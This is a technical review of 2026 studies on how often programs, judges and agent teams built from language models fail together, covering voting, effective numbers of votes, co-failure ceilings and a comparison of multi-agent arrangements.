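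The agents' programs failed on the same inputs more often than the students' programs did in 1986. When one agent's version failed, a second version picked at random also failed about 15% of the time, compared with 2% for the students. Joint failures were only 3.7 times as common as independence predicts, compared with ten times in 1986, but that count treats an input that makes two versions fail the same as one that makes eighteen fail. In the worst groups of three, all three versions failed on 419 inputs, and the published averages are consistent with a simple model in which 18 of the 48 versions share those 419 failures.

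The shared failures came mainly from one mistake in two of the 15 conditions. The program has to check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. Many versions used the circle that passes through all three points, which isn't always the smallest circle that contains them. For points at (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1), the circle through all three has a radius of 13, but a circle of radius 5 is enough to contain them. Given a radius of 6, these versions wrongly answer that the points don't fit.

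Ron and colleagues trace most of the errors to weaknesses in the specification. Their explanation seems right for a smaller group of failures, where the wording leaves open how to measure an angle and rounding then gives two different answers. The circle mistake looks more like a geometry error than a problem with the specification.

Using a different language or tool made little difference. Among pairs in which both versions failed at least once, the two versions failed on exactly the same inputs in 65% of pairs from the same tool, 55% of pairs from different tools, and 55% of pairs in different languages.

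Voting among three versions reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131. Most of this improvement came from outvoting a single version that failed on 10,469 inputs. The other 47 versions averaged 173 failures, which isn't far above 131. Voting did little about the shared circle mistake. About 38% of versions had it, so about 31% of groups of three had a majority with it. None of the 11 versions written with Codex failed on any input, so using Codex would have worked better than taking three versions at random.

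### Twelve models and 224 problems

A single specification might be unusual. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) used 224 programming-contest problems, excluding those that nearly all programs solved or nearly all failed. Twelve models wrote solutions in five languages, with three prompt styles and five attempts per combination. Most of the models were small or no longer new, but they included DeepSeek-v3.2 and the 120-billion-parameter version of GPT-OSS. The researchers discarded the 41% of programs that failed at least one of three basic tests. Another 40% were completely correct, and 19% passed the basic tests but failed others.

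For each pair of programs tested on a problem with *T* tests, the study compared the number of tests both failed with the number expected by chance, *F*₁*F*₂/*T*, where *F*₁ and *F*₂ are the numbers each program failed. If two programs each fail two tests out of ten, chance predicts an overlap of 0.4. The actual overlap was higher by 2.04 standard deviations on average, and 66% of pairs departed significantly from independence. On edge cases, such as inputs of the largest permitted size, the average rose to 3.39. Part of that rise may only reflect the larger number of tests, because two programs that fail exactly the same tests overlap by √(*T* − 1) standard deviations more than chance predicts, which is 3 for ten ordinary tests and about 4.4 for the twenty or so edge cases.

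They then simulated voting and measured how much of the possible benefit it achieved:

$$\text{effectiveness} = \frac{R_{\text{vote}} - R_{\text{single}}}{R_{\text{independent}} - R_{\text{single}}}.$$

*R* is the share of problems on which every test comes out right. The three values are for the actual vote, for the group's average member, and for a vote among members with the same failure rates but independent failures. An effectiveness of 1 would mean that correlation did not lower the vote's *R*.

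| Group | Three versions | Five versions |
|---|---|---|
| All groups | 0.43 | 0.44 |
| Same model throughout | 0.27 | 0.24 |
| At least two models | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| Same language throughout | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| At least two languages | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| Same prompt style throughout | 0.41 | 0.42 |
| At least two prompt styles | 0.44 | 0.44 |

The share of problems solved rose from 0.88 for one version to 0.90 for three and 0.91 for five. Using different models helped most, and changing the prompt hardly mattered. Groups of five from a single model had a higher absolute score, 0.94, but only because strong models passed the basic tests more often and so supplied more of those groups.

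The independent benchmark assumes that a program is equally likely to fail any test on a problem. In practice some tests are harder, and independently written programs tend to fail together on those, as Eckhardt and Lee described. The shortfall includes this effect as well as any that are specific to language models. Whatever its cause, the shortfall still matters to someone who relies on the vote.

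The results of voting depended heavily on the choice of models. GPT-OSS and Gemini 2.0 Flash had the least correlated failures of any pair, and groups of five versions drawn from them achieved 69% of the possible gain. With one pair of weaker models, voting among five versions made the results worse. No combination beat the best single model. The most reliable pair, GPT-4.1-mini with GPT-OSS, solved 97% of problems, while GPT-OSS alone solved 98%.

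Nogueira and colleagues also read about 650 of the faulty programs. On one problem, 34 programs failed in 16 different patterns, but most had the same underlying fault. They judged a grid by totals such as its dimensions when the answer depended on how the values were laid out. Programs like these may fail separately on one set of tests and together on another, so low measured overlap doesn't guarantee low overlap on new inputs.

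### Human and model programs in pairs

The remaining study gives the best evidence for Littlewood and Miller's idea that programs written by different methods can fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent. In *Effectiveness of LLM-based Software Diversity for Reliability Improvement*, Almeida, Gashi and colleagues (2026) collected human submissions to an online programming contest, written before language models were in common use. Removing the useless ones left 15,295 programs for one problem, 2,840 for a second and 935 for a third. Fourteen models then wrote 24,800 programs for each problem in C, C++, Java and Pascal.

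The researchers combined programs in pairs and counted a failure only when both members failed on the same test. They divided the average failure rate of single programs by that of the pairs to get an improvement factor. If programs with an average failure rate of *p* failed independently, this factor would be *p*/*p*² = 1/*p*. The researchers varied *p* by removing the least reliable programs from the collection step by step, and calculated the factor at each value.

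The first problem is to find the longest sequence that a simple arithmetic rule produces from a range of starting numbers. At an average failure rate of 1 in 10,000, two programs that failed independently would fail together 10,000 times less often than a single program fails. The factor was 168 for pairs of human programs, about 3,340 for pairs of model programs, and about 6,340 for mixed pairs. In some of the other collections, mixed pairs did better than independence would predict. Mixed pairs have this advantage because human and model programs tended to fail on different tests. About 43% of human programs failed on a group of 3,725 of the 5,000 tests, compared with only about 2.5% of the programs from commercial models.

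On another problem, about whether one number divides the factorial of another, mixed pairs again did best when the programs' average failure rate was 1 in 100,000. Their factor was 407, compared with 212 for human pairs and 119 for model pairs. All three are far below the 100,000 that independent failures would give.

Pairing programs can improve reliability by a factor in the hundreds even if the faulty ones fail on the same inputs, because most programs in the more reliable collections never failed. If 1% of programs have a fault that makes them all fail on the same inputs, pairing still improves reliability a hundredfold, because only one faulty program in 100 has a faulty partner. Before the less reliable programs were filtered out, pairing human and model programs gave factors of about 2.3, 8 and 15 on the three problems. The largest factors come from collections in which a few faults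 account for all the remaining failures. Almeida and colleagues warn against relying on the factor of 2.9 million for human programs paired with programs from smaller, openly available models.

### Where the 2026 studies agree and differ

In all three studies, programs written by language models failed together more often than they would have if their failures were independent, but combining them still reduced failures on average. In the two studies that simulated votes, a user who knew which model or tool was best would have done at least as well with a single program from it. Users don't always know this, and a vote among unfamiliar models gives them some protection against picking a very bad one.

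The studies disagree most about the effect of using different programming languages. Nogueira and colleagues found that mixing languages raised the effectiveness of three versions from 0.37 to 0.44, while Ron and colleagues found that most of the failing pairs of programs in different languages failed identically. Almeida and colleagues report an improvement factor of 44,378 for model programs in C++ paired with model programs in Java, at a failure rate where independent failures would give 20,000. That figure comes from one problem, in a range where few faulty programs remain, so the results over 224 problems are the better guide.

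The human and model pairs also aren't directly comparable with the votes. A pair counts as a success if either program is right, but when the two disagree, someone has to choose between them. A vote needs no such judgement, though it fails whenever the majority is wrong. An orchestrator that receives two answers to the same question has to make that choice itself. It would achieve the factors for pairs only if it always recognised the right answer, and each wrong choice would reduce the gain.

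## Panels of language models that vote

When workers give conflicting answers, an orchestrator can let them vote. Developers often do this when they use language models as judges, for example to decide which of two chatbot replies is better. The mathematical case for voting dates from 1785 and assumes that voters make errors independently, a condition that panels of language models don't meet.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

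The Marquis de Condorcet's jury theorem applies to a group choosing between two options, such as guilty and innocent. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems*, it assumes majority voting and voters who are competent and independent. In the simplest version, each voter picks the right option with the same probability *p*, and knowing that one voter is wrong doesn't change the chance that another is. If *p* is above one half, the group is more likely to be right as it grows, with a probability that approaches 1, but if *p* is below one half, a larger group is more likely to be wrong.

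If each voter is right 70% of the time and the voters' errors are independent, a majority vote among three is right 78% of the time, among nine 90%, and among 101 more than 99.99%.

Dietrich and List, in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, argue that votes are independent only if the truth is the latest cause they all share. Jurors in a trial also share the evidence. If a forged letter makes an innocent defendant look guilty, adding a hundred jurors who read the same letter won't help. A misleading question can likewise cause a panel of models to fail together, much as a hard input did with the separately written programs. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) replaced the independence premise with a more defensible one and proved a more modest theorem, in which large crowds are fallible but still better than small groups.

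### The effective number of votes

Survey statisticians have long known that ten answers from one household are worth less than ten from different households. The same formula applies to a panel of *k* judges. If φ is the correlation between two judges' errors, averaged over all pairs, the effective number of votes is

$$k_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\varphi}.$$

Suppose each judge's error has variance *v*. The average of *k* such errors has variance *v*[1 + (*k* − 1)φ]/*k*, while the average of *m* independent errors has variance *v*/*m*. The effective number is the *m* that makes these variances equal. The expression in brackets is the same one that widened the spread of daily failures when many jobs shared a coordinator.

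The effective number of judges falls from *k* when φ = 0 to 1 when φ = 1. For values in between, it can never exceed 1/φ, because the (*k* − 1)φ in the denominator grows with *k*. If φ is 0.39, three judges count as about 1.7 votes, nine as 2.2, and a million as 2.6.

The effective number describes how precisely a panel measures something. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, show what can happen when people ignore it. They had ten judges compare two sets of answers on 100 questions, and repeated the comparison on many random samples of questions. Treating the 1,000 votes as independent gave a statistically significant difference in 79% of the samples, while counting each question once gave one in 52%. They also warn that the effective number doesn't predict how often the majority is right.

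### Nine judges and 1,000 questions

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, compared a panel's accuracy with what independent judges would achieve. The nine judges came from seven model families and included GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. Each read a premise and a hypothesis and answered in one word whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. For example, "A man is asleep on a train" neither entails nor contradicts "The man is going to work". A hundred people had labelled each item, and their most common label counted as correct.

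On MNLI, the main set of 1,000 items, the average judge was right 67.5% of the time. The mean correlation between errors was 0.391, so when one judge was wrong, another was also wrong about 59% of the time, compared with 32% if their errors had been independent. The nine judges were therefore worth 2.18 independent votes (95% interval 2.07 to 2.31).

If there were only two possible answers, a majority of nine independent judges with this accuracy would be right about 87% of the time. With three possible answers, the wrong votes can split, which raised accuracy to about 94% in Kohli's simulation of independent judges. The real panel scored 72.0%, and the best single judge, the fairly small Qwen3-32B, scored 71.8%.

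All nine judges were right on 290 items and all nine were wrong on 51. If their errors had been independent, all nine would have been right on about 29 items and all nine wrong on fewer than one. The judges all gave the same answer on 319 items, and that answer was wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% for independent judges.

Kohli repeated the test on three more sets of 1,000 items. SNLI uses the same task with different texts. In AlphaNLI, the judge picks the better of two explanations, and in RewardBench, it picks the better of two chatbot replies.

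| Test | Effective votes | Accuracy predicted for independent judges | Accuracy of the panel | Accuracy of the best judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 2.18 | 94.0% | 72.0% | 71.8% |
| SNLI | 2.35 | 91.7% | 77.7% | 84.2% |
| AlphaNLI | 2.48 | 96.3% | 88.7% | 91.2% |
| RewardBench | 1.99 | 99.5% | 92.7% | 95.5% |

Some of the errors on the first test are debatable. On 22 of the 51 items that every judge got wrong, fewer than half of the people had chosen the official answer. But the correlation was even higher, at 0.44, on RewardBench, which has clear right answers.

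Rewording the prompt or reversing the order of the labels hardly changed the result. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the correlation to 0.456 and lowered the panel's accuracy to 69.2%. Using models from different companies didn't help much either. Pairs from the same family had a correlation of about 0.44, compared with 0.39 for pairs from different families. The highest correlation, 0.60, was between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

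At φ = 0.391, a panel of similar judges is worth at most 1/φ, or about 2.6 votes, however many judges it has. Li, Yu and Li came close to testing this limit in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026), where they had 32 models judge samples from MNLI, SNLI and AlphaNLI. By the same formula, the 32 judges were worth between 1.97 and 2.23 votes, slightly fewer than Kohli's nine judges were worth.

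Stronger models don't solve the problem. Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of 0.21 among ten judges built from five small open models, so the ten were worth 3.5 independent votes. GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 had a correlation of 0.56 on RewardBench, so the three were worth 1.4. Elliot Kim and colleagues had already found in a survey of more than 350 models that errors become more correlated as accuracy rises. Dietrich and Spiekermann argue in *Jury Theorems* that competence and independence are in tension for voters in general.

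### Difficulty and the counting of votes

Separately written programs fail together because some inputs are harder than others, and the same could be true of judges and questions. Kohli tested this by sorting the items into three groups by how much the 100 people disagreed about them. Within each group, Kohli measured how often each judge mistook one label for another, then simulated judges that made the same mistakes at the same rates but independently of one another. The simulated panel did worse on contentious items, as a real one would. Difficulty measured this way explained only 6.8% of the 22-point gap between 94% and 72%. With ten groups instead of three, it explained 13.5%.

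In another test, Kohli shuffled each judge's errors among items in the same group. This preserves each judge's error rate on easy and hard items but removes any other connection between the judges. The mean correlation fell to 0.06, and none of 10,000 shuffles came near 0.391.

These tests rule out difficulty *for people* as the main explanation. Eckhardt and Lee's model, though, depends on the share of language models that fail on a question, and a question can be easy for people but hard for almost every language model. We can't tell from the language models' answers alone whether such a question is hard for them or whether they share a misconception about it, but the vote goes wrong in either case.

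Kohli's estimate for human panels indicates roughly how much correlation ordinary difficulty produces. Kohli randomly drew ten labels from each MNLI item's hundred human labels and treated them as ten voters. Because the draws are independent, only differences between items can correlate the voters. The ten voters were equivalent to 5.8 independent voters, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.08.

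Better ways of counting the votes recovered little of the gap. Kohli first weighted each judge's vote by the judge's accuracy on other items. The accuracies on MNLI ranged from 64% to 72%, so the four best judges had less total weight than the five worst and could not overturn a five-to-four majority. The weights could only settle the 11 ties, and accuracy rose from 72.0% to 72.2%.

The Dawid–Skene method, from 1979, estimates each judge's error pattern from the votes alone. It assumes that judges' errors are independent given the correct label, so judges who share a mistake look reliable because they agree. The method lowered accuracy on MNLI to 70.7%. On AlphaNLI it raised accuracy from 88.7% to 89.5%, which closed 10.5% of the gap and was the best result of any stable method. A rule that gives less weight to judges with correlated errors closed 21% of the gap on RewardBench but did worse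 than a plain majority vote on AlphaNLI.

A rule could do much better only if it identified the questions the majority gets wrong, and a fixed weight for each judge can't do that. Hossain and colleagues found that leaving out one cluster of similar judges would have corrected 104 of 319 wrong majorities on RewardBench. But they tried two ways of discounting similar judges when ranking a panel's decisions by reliability, and neither beat a plain majority across eight fact-checking datasets.

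### When every model is wrong

Since all nine of Kohli's judges were wrong on 5.1% of the MNLI items, no method of choosing among their answers could have scored above 94.9%. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, applies this argument to any group of models. The *co-failure rate*, *c*, is the share of questions on which every member is wrong. On those questions, a system that returns one of the members' answers must be wrong too, so

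$$\text{accuracy} \le 1 - c.$$

The limit holds for a vote, for a *router*, which sends each question to one model, and for a *cascade*, which tries a cheap model first and uses a stronger one if the first model's confidence seems low. Compared with always using the best member, any of these systems can gain at most the share of questions that the best member gets wrong, minus *c*.

People who combine models usually look at the correlation between pairs of models, but that correlation doesn't determine *c*. Chen proves this with an example that uses three models. Suppose there are four equally common types of question, and two groups of three models answer them as follows.

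| Type of question | First group: models that are wrong | Second group: models that are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | A, B and C |
| 2 | B and C | A |
| 3 | A and C | B |
| 4 | A and B | C |

In both groups, each model is wrong half the time. Any two models in a group are wrong together on one of the four types of question, as often as if they were independent, so the correlation between them is zero. These pairwise figures don't determine the co-failure rate, which is 0 in the first group and 25% in the second, or the accuracy of a majority vote, which is 25% in the first group and 75% in the second. The vote is less accurate in the first group even though that group has the higher ceiling.

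When the correlation between models' errors is close to 1, a majority vote is barely more accurate than a single model, because the models nearly always vote alike. *Unanimously Bullish* (2026) compares trading calls by Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek, whose errors had a correlation of 0.96. Their majority was right 59.9% of the time, about as often as a single model, whereas a majority of independent voters would have been right 64.9% of the time.

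Chen measured how often 67 models from 21 providers all failed on the same question. The models included GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and many small models. On 330 competition mathematics questions that required a written answer, all 67 were wrong on 17, a co-failure rate of 5.2% (95% interval 3.0% to 8.1%). The best model scored 83.6%, so a perfect router, which always picks a model that is right if there is one, could have gained at most 11.2 points.

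Chen then used the pairwise correlations to predict how often all the models would fail together. The simplest version of the calculation assumes that each model's result depends on the question's hidden difficulty, which affects all the models and follows a bell curve, and on luck specific to that model. Fitted to the data, this version predicts that all 67 models fail on 2.1% of questions. A version that fits every pair of models separately predicts 2.3%. The simple prediction is exact for two models but falls further below the true rate as the group grows.

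Chen's explanation is that some questions defeat every model at once. If a share *s* of questions does so, and each of *m* models otherwise errs independently with probability *a*, then

$$c = s + (1-s)\,a^m.$$

As in the beta-factor model for pumps, adding members shrinks only the second term.

Seventeen questions is a small sample, and a wrong answer key or a flawed question can also make every model appear to fail. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 305 multiple-choice questions, and all 15 missed the same five. The paper attributes one of these failures to ambiguity and another to a document that the question referred to but did not include. An orchestrator that leaves a necessary document out of every assignment would cause the same kind of failure.

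### Choosing an option and writing an answer

The format of a question has a large effect on how often models fail together. Among 130 multiple-choice questions in graduate-level science, Chen found none that all 52 models got wrong. Chen then removed the options and asked 18 models to write their own answers. All 18 were wrong on ten of the 79 questions with complete results (12.7%, interval 6.2% to 22.0%). Average accuracy fell from 66% to 51% for the models that took both versions.

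A panel of five language models graded the written answers, and the co-failure rate depends on how many of them had to approve an answer. It was 3.8% when one approval was enough and 24.1% when all five were required. Even the lowest rate is above the zero found for multiple choice.

Guessing explains much of the difference. If 18 models guess at random among four options, at least one of them is right 99.4% of the time. A low co-failure rate on multiple-choice questions can therefore make a group look more knowledgeable than it is.

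On the legal test, at least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, while a vote among them was right on 84.3% and the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 90.5%. Manrique and colleagues conclude that the group has the answer but voting can't recover it. However, at least one of 15 models guessing at random would be right 98.7% of the time, so the 98.4% is weak evidence of collective knowledge. Their other finding better explains the vote's low accuracy. When models missed a question, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average, so the wrong votes rarely split.

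Picking the right answer from those the members give is hard in practice. Chen trained a router to predict the best model for each question, and it captured about 9% of the possible gain, statistically indistinguishable from zero. GPT-5-mini, given each question and a description of every model's strengths, picked the model with the best overall score every time.

In all of these tests, models answer short questions and the system selects from their answers. An agent on a long job can also open a source, run a program or notice that two results conflict. An orchestrator can write an answer that no worker gave, so Chen's ceiling doesn't apply to such a system. The agents also have more opportunities to make mistakes, and no panel result shows whether the added abilities outweigh the added risk of error.

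### Whether diversity is worth weaker members

Most of the comparisons so far measure the vote against the best member, which the user may not be able to identify in advance. Voting looks much better when compared with the average member. In the legal test, the average model scored 74.6%, so the vote gained almost ten points and beat 11 of the 15 models. Kohli's panel gained 4.5 points over its average judge on MNLI. In *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of labels for online shopping products, 21 combinations of model and prompt were worth only 2.6 independent votes, yet the panel beat each of them.

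A panel's vote tends to score lower than its best member when the other members are much weaker. Chen tested all 455 possible groups of three from 15 models. On hard questions, the vote scored on average ten points below the best model in the group, and on an easier mix of questions, two points below.

Diversity helps a panel when its members are of similar quality. Chen took six models that scored between 74% and 86.5% on hard multiple-choice questions and compared votes among different models with votes among repeated answers from the best one. Errors had a correlation of 0.80 among the repeated answers and 0.42 among the different models. With three answers per vote, the different models scored 2.7 points higher on average, and they scored higher in all 60 random splits of the data. On mathematics questions the advantage was 2.0 points, which was not statistically significant. An orchestrator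 that takes a vote among several copies of its best model could probably do a little better with different models of similar quality.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula that shows how much quality is worth giving up for diversity. They consider two models that check the same claims. If the models accept false claims at rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, and their errors have correlation φ, then the share of false claims that both accept is

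$$p_1p_2 + \varphi\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}.$$

The first term is the overlap expected by chance, and the second is the extra overlap from correlation. Suppose each model accepts 20% of false claims and φ is 0.36. Both models then accept the same 9.8% of false claims. Lowering φ to 0.26 reduces this to 8.2%, while lowering both error rates to 15% and keeping φ at 0.36 reduces it to 6.8%. The pair with the lower φ loses its advantage if its models' error rates rise to about 23%.

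Gorbett and colleagues used *probes*, simple classifiers trained on a model's internal activity, to read the verdicts of 15 open models. With one kind of probe, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but joint acceptance of false claims fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another kind, joint acceptance rose from 8.4% to 8.9% even though the correlation fell. A checker's accuracy therefore matters more than whether it comes from another company.

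Replacing a strong model with a weaker one can make a panel more accurate if the strong models make the same errors. Li and colleagues started with the five or seven most accurate of their 32 models and replaced one or two. On every dataset, they found replacements that raised the panel's accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 points, although the models they removed ranked among the six most accurate and the ones they added ranked 15th or lower. They chose and scored these panels on the same questions, so some of these small gains may be luck.

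Selecting a panel this way requires questions with known answers. Gorbett and colleagues offer a partial check for when none are available. They give two models a claim and its opposite, such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-two" and "Sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two". A model that accepts both must be wrong about one, so if both models accept both, they must share an error. The fraction of pairs for which this happens is a lower limit on how often the models accept the same false claim. On three of the datasets, 8% to 37% of what two models jointly accepted was false, and the check could prove only 2% to 11%. It misses errors when both models accept the false claim and reject the true one, because their answers are then consistent.

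## The 260-configuration comparison of agent topologies

Panels of judges answer short questions and don't divide the work. Kim and colleagues, from Google and MIT, compared arrangements of agents, including teams with and without an orchestrator, on longer tasks such as researching a question on the web or analysing a company's finances. Their first version, from December 2025, covered 180 configurations, and a 2026 revision covered 260. Each configuration combines one arrangement of agents, one language model and one set of tasks.

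### Five arrangements on a similar budget

| Arrangement | Agents | Who communicates | How the team reaches a result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single | One | Nobody | The agent gives its answer |
| Independent | Three | Nobody | A final step joins the three outputs, with no vote and no comparison |
| Centralized | An orchestrator and three workers | Each worker with the orchestrator, for up to five rounds | The orchestrator combines the workers' results |
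| Decentralized (peer) | Three | Everyone with everyone, for three rounds of debate | The agents reach a consensus by voting |
| Hybrid | An orchestrator and workers | As in the centralized team, plus some messages between workers | The orchestrator combines the workers' results |

The study adds no evidence on voting among agents that work separately. Its independent agents never vote, and its peers vote only after reading each other's arguments, which may make their errors more alike. The study does compare workers with and without an orchestrator, although the centralized team also gets an extra agent and more rounds of work.

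The main comparison tested nine models, three each from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, ranging from Gemini 2.0 Flash to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. All are now at least a year old. The tasks were 50 questions of the kind a junior financial analyst answers, 100 web-research questions, 100 office tasks such as scheduling and email, and 100 crafting problems from Minecraft. The revision added 20 software repairs and 20 command-line tasks.

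A team could outperform a single agent just by doing more work, so Kim and colleagues matched the number of reasoning tokens they used, at an average of 4,800 per attempt. Tokens are the word fragments that models read and write. A single agent averaged 7.2 turns and a centralized team 27.7, so the single agent had about 670 reasoning tokens per turn and the team had about 170.

The match is incomplete. Centralized teams and single agents succeeded almost equally often, but the teams had less than a third as many successes per token, which implies that they used about three times as many tokens. The paper also describes the number of steps as matched, but its listed settings allow a single agent 10 steps and a centralized team's three workers a combined 45.

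### Results by task

The table gives the share of tasks completed, averaged over nine models in each row.

| Task | Single | Independent | Centralized | Peer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | 55% | 63% | 61% |
| Web research | 32% | 21% | 32% | 35% |
| Office jobs | 63% | 56% | 62% | 66% |
| Crafting | 57% | 17% | 28% | 33% |
| Software repair | 52% | 44% | 51% | 49% |
| Command line | 34% | 35% | 28% | 32% |

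Centralized teams completed 80.8% more of the financial tasks than single agents, but only half as many of the crafting tasks. Teams of peers did best on web research, 9.2% above the single agent. Hybrid teams completed 60% of the financial tasks and 62% of the office tasks, close to the centralized teams' results. They completed 35% of the crafting tasks, a slightly smaller drop from the single agent than centralized teams had.

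Kim and colleagues attribute the difference between finance and crafting to how well each task divides. In a financial analysis, one agent can study revenue, another costs and a third the competitors, without waiting for the others. In Minecraft, every action changes the inventory that the next action depends on. To make a wooden pickaxe, for example, a player turns logs into planks and some of the planks into sticks, then combines three planks with two sticks. Suppose the team has three planks. One worker plans to turn two into sticks, while another plans to use all three in the pickaxe. Each plan is valid for the inventory its worker saw, but the team can't carry out both.

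A single agent avoids this problem because it sees the inventory after each move. A team has to pass that information around, and under a fixed budget every message leaves fewer tokens for planning. All four kinds of team did 39% to 70% worse than a single agent on crafting. This can happen even if the workers don't share a fault or copy each other's mistakes, so a drop in a team's success rate is not in itself a sign of correlated failure.

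In the first version, using several agents changed the success rate by an average of −3.5% across the four original sets of tasks and all kinds of team, with a 95% interval from −18.6% to +25.7%. This average is little help in choosing an arrangement, because the effect on a particular task can be large in either direction.

The two coding rows are much less certain than the others. With only 20 tasks, the 95% interval for one model in one arrangement extends about 20 percentage points either way. Independent teams had the highest average on the command-line tasks by only half a point, but this is still notable because they are the teams with no check on their work.

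Teams help less when a single agent is already good, and this result survived Kim and colleagues' statistical checks better than any other. They put the threshold at a single-agent success rate of about 45%. On the coding tasks, 15 of the 16 combinations of model and benchmark fitted the rule. Some of that agreement may be luck, because a model that happens to do badly alone on 20 tasks will probably do better on a second attempt, with or without a team. But luck alone does not easily explain why GPT-5-nano completed one of 20 software repairs alone and seven in a centralized team.

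Kim and colleagues also fitted a formula that predicts a configuration's success rate and, by their count, picks the best arrangement for 87% of configurations that weren't used to fit it. It did less well on three newer models, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash. For all three, it wrongly predicted that hybrid teams would do best on web research.

### How many agents

The number of turns grew faster than the number of agents. Kim and colleagues fitted the curve

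$$\text{turns} = 2.72\,(n+0.5)^{1.724},$$

where *n* is the number of agents. It gives about 69 turns for six agents and 157 for ten. If the budget stays at 4,800 tokens, ten agents have about 30 tokens for each turn, hardly enough for a sentence or two. From this, Kim and colleagues infer a ceiling of three or four agents. Their own test with up to nine agents is less clear-cut: Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven, while centralized teams running Gemini 2.5 Pro gained little beyond five.

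*Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (2026), a theoretical paper, describes another limit, specific to the orchestrator. When *N* workers each send a report of *m* tokens, the orchestrator can read all the reports only if *Nm* tokens fit in its context window. Beyond that point, adding a worker can dilute the useful information instead of adding to it.

Both limits depend on what is held fixed. *Agensh* (2026) fixed the time instead of the tokens, giving self-organizing teams of GPT-5.6 Sol agents six hours for each of five demanding tasks. The average share of tests passed rose from 19.3% with one agent to 20.7% with eight, 26.5% with 32 and 28.8% with 128. On one task, 1,024 agents reached 55.1%, against 33.9% for one agent. Larger teams can therefore still be worthwhile for a user who cares more about time than cost, though 128 agents working for six hours can use far more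 tokens than one. These teams also used a newer model and were organized differently, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the budget.

### The figure of 17.2

The best-known numbers in the study are its "error amplification" factors of 17.2 for independent teams, 7.8 for peers, 5.1 for hybrids and 4.4 for centralized teams. According to Google's summary, amplification is the rate at which one agent's mistake reaches the final result, and the orchestrator catches errors before they spread. A reader could easily take the 17.2 to mean that independent teams fail 17 times as often as a single agent.

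The first version of the paper defined the factor as a team's failure probability divided by a single agent's. Single agents failed 53.4% of the time on the four original sets of tasks, so the factor could not have exceeded 1/0.534, or about 1.9, even for a team that failed every time. The last column below gives the actual ratios, calculated from the published success rates.

| Arrangement | Published amplification factor | Success rate | Failure rate relative to a single agent |
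|---|---|---|---|
| Single | 1.0 | 46.6% | 1.00 |
| Independent | 17.2 | 37.0% | 1.18 |
| Peer | 7.8 | 47.7% | 0.98 |
| Hybrid | 5.1 | 45.2% | 1.03 |
| Centralized | 4.4 | 46.3% | 1.01 |

Peers have a much higher amplification factor than centralized teams and a slightly higher success rate.

The revised paper calls the published factors "trace-level" because they come from analyzing the tokens in execution traces, the records of what the agents wrote and did during a run. It distinguishes them from a task-level factor, which compares how often the final result is wrong. An agent can write many mistaken intermediate statements and still finish the task, or make one mistake that ruins it, so users can't tell from the trace-level factor how often to expect a wrong answer.

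A derivation in *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) leads to the same conclusion without using the success rates. Suppose each of *n* agents does one part of a job and gets it wrong with probability *p*, and the job fails if any part is wrong. When the errors are independent, the chance of failure relative to a single agent's is

$$\frac{1-(1-p)^n}{p} \le n.$$

With three agents, the ratio can't exceed 3. The derivation assumes independence, but the limit also holds for correlated errors, because the chance that at least one of several events happens is never greater than the sum of their separate chances. Correlation between the agents therefore can't explain a ratio of 17.2. For a team of three to fail 17.2 times as often as a single agent, each worker would have to make errors at least 5.7 times as often as that agent.

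Kim and colleagues also report the rate of factual errors, which shows much less amplification. Compared with a single agent, the rate was on average 22.7% lower in teams whose agents could communicate and 4.6% higher in independent teams, an "amplification" of 1.05.

The regression that relates these factors to performance doesn't make them more credible. In the first version, amplification appeared to do more harm on tasks with many tools (*p* = 0.007). In the revision, that effect changed sign and was no longer significant (*p* = 0.332). The interaction between amplification and the single agent's success rate was significant at the usual threshold (*p* = 0.022), but it wasn't among the three predictors, out of 19, that remained significant after correction for multiple testing.

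A more basic problem with the regression is that Kim and colleagues assign each arrangement a single value for each of amplification, overhead, message density, redundancy and efficiency, and use those values for every set of tasks. Five arrangements provide only five distinct values of each measure, which is enough to separate the effects of at most four such measures, but the formula contains five. So we can't tell from the regression whether centralized teams do better than independent ones because errors spread less or because of some other difference between them.

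### What the orchestrator seems to catch

Even without the amplification factors, Kim and colleagues' breakdown of errors by type is evidence that the agents in a team correct one another. A single agent contradicted itself at a rate of 12% to 19%, depending on the configuration, compared with 9.1% in centralized teams, 11.5% among peers and 16.8% in independent teams. The difference was larger for omissions, where an agent overlooks something already established. Those rates were 16% to 25% for a single agent, 8.3% in centralized teams, 11.2% among peers and 24.1% in independent teams.

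This fits the idea that the orchestrator acts as a checkpoint, though peers achieved most of the same reduction without one. Teams also made errors that a lone agent can't make, such as misunderstanding a message or assigning the same work twice. The rate of these coordination failures was 1.8% in centralized teams, 3.2% among peers and 12.4% in hybrids, whose agents had the most complicated rules to follow. Fewer errors of these types did not mean more completed tasks, since centralized teams had almost the same overall success rate as a single agent.

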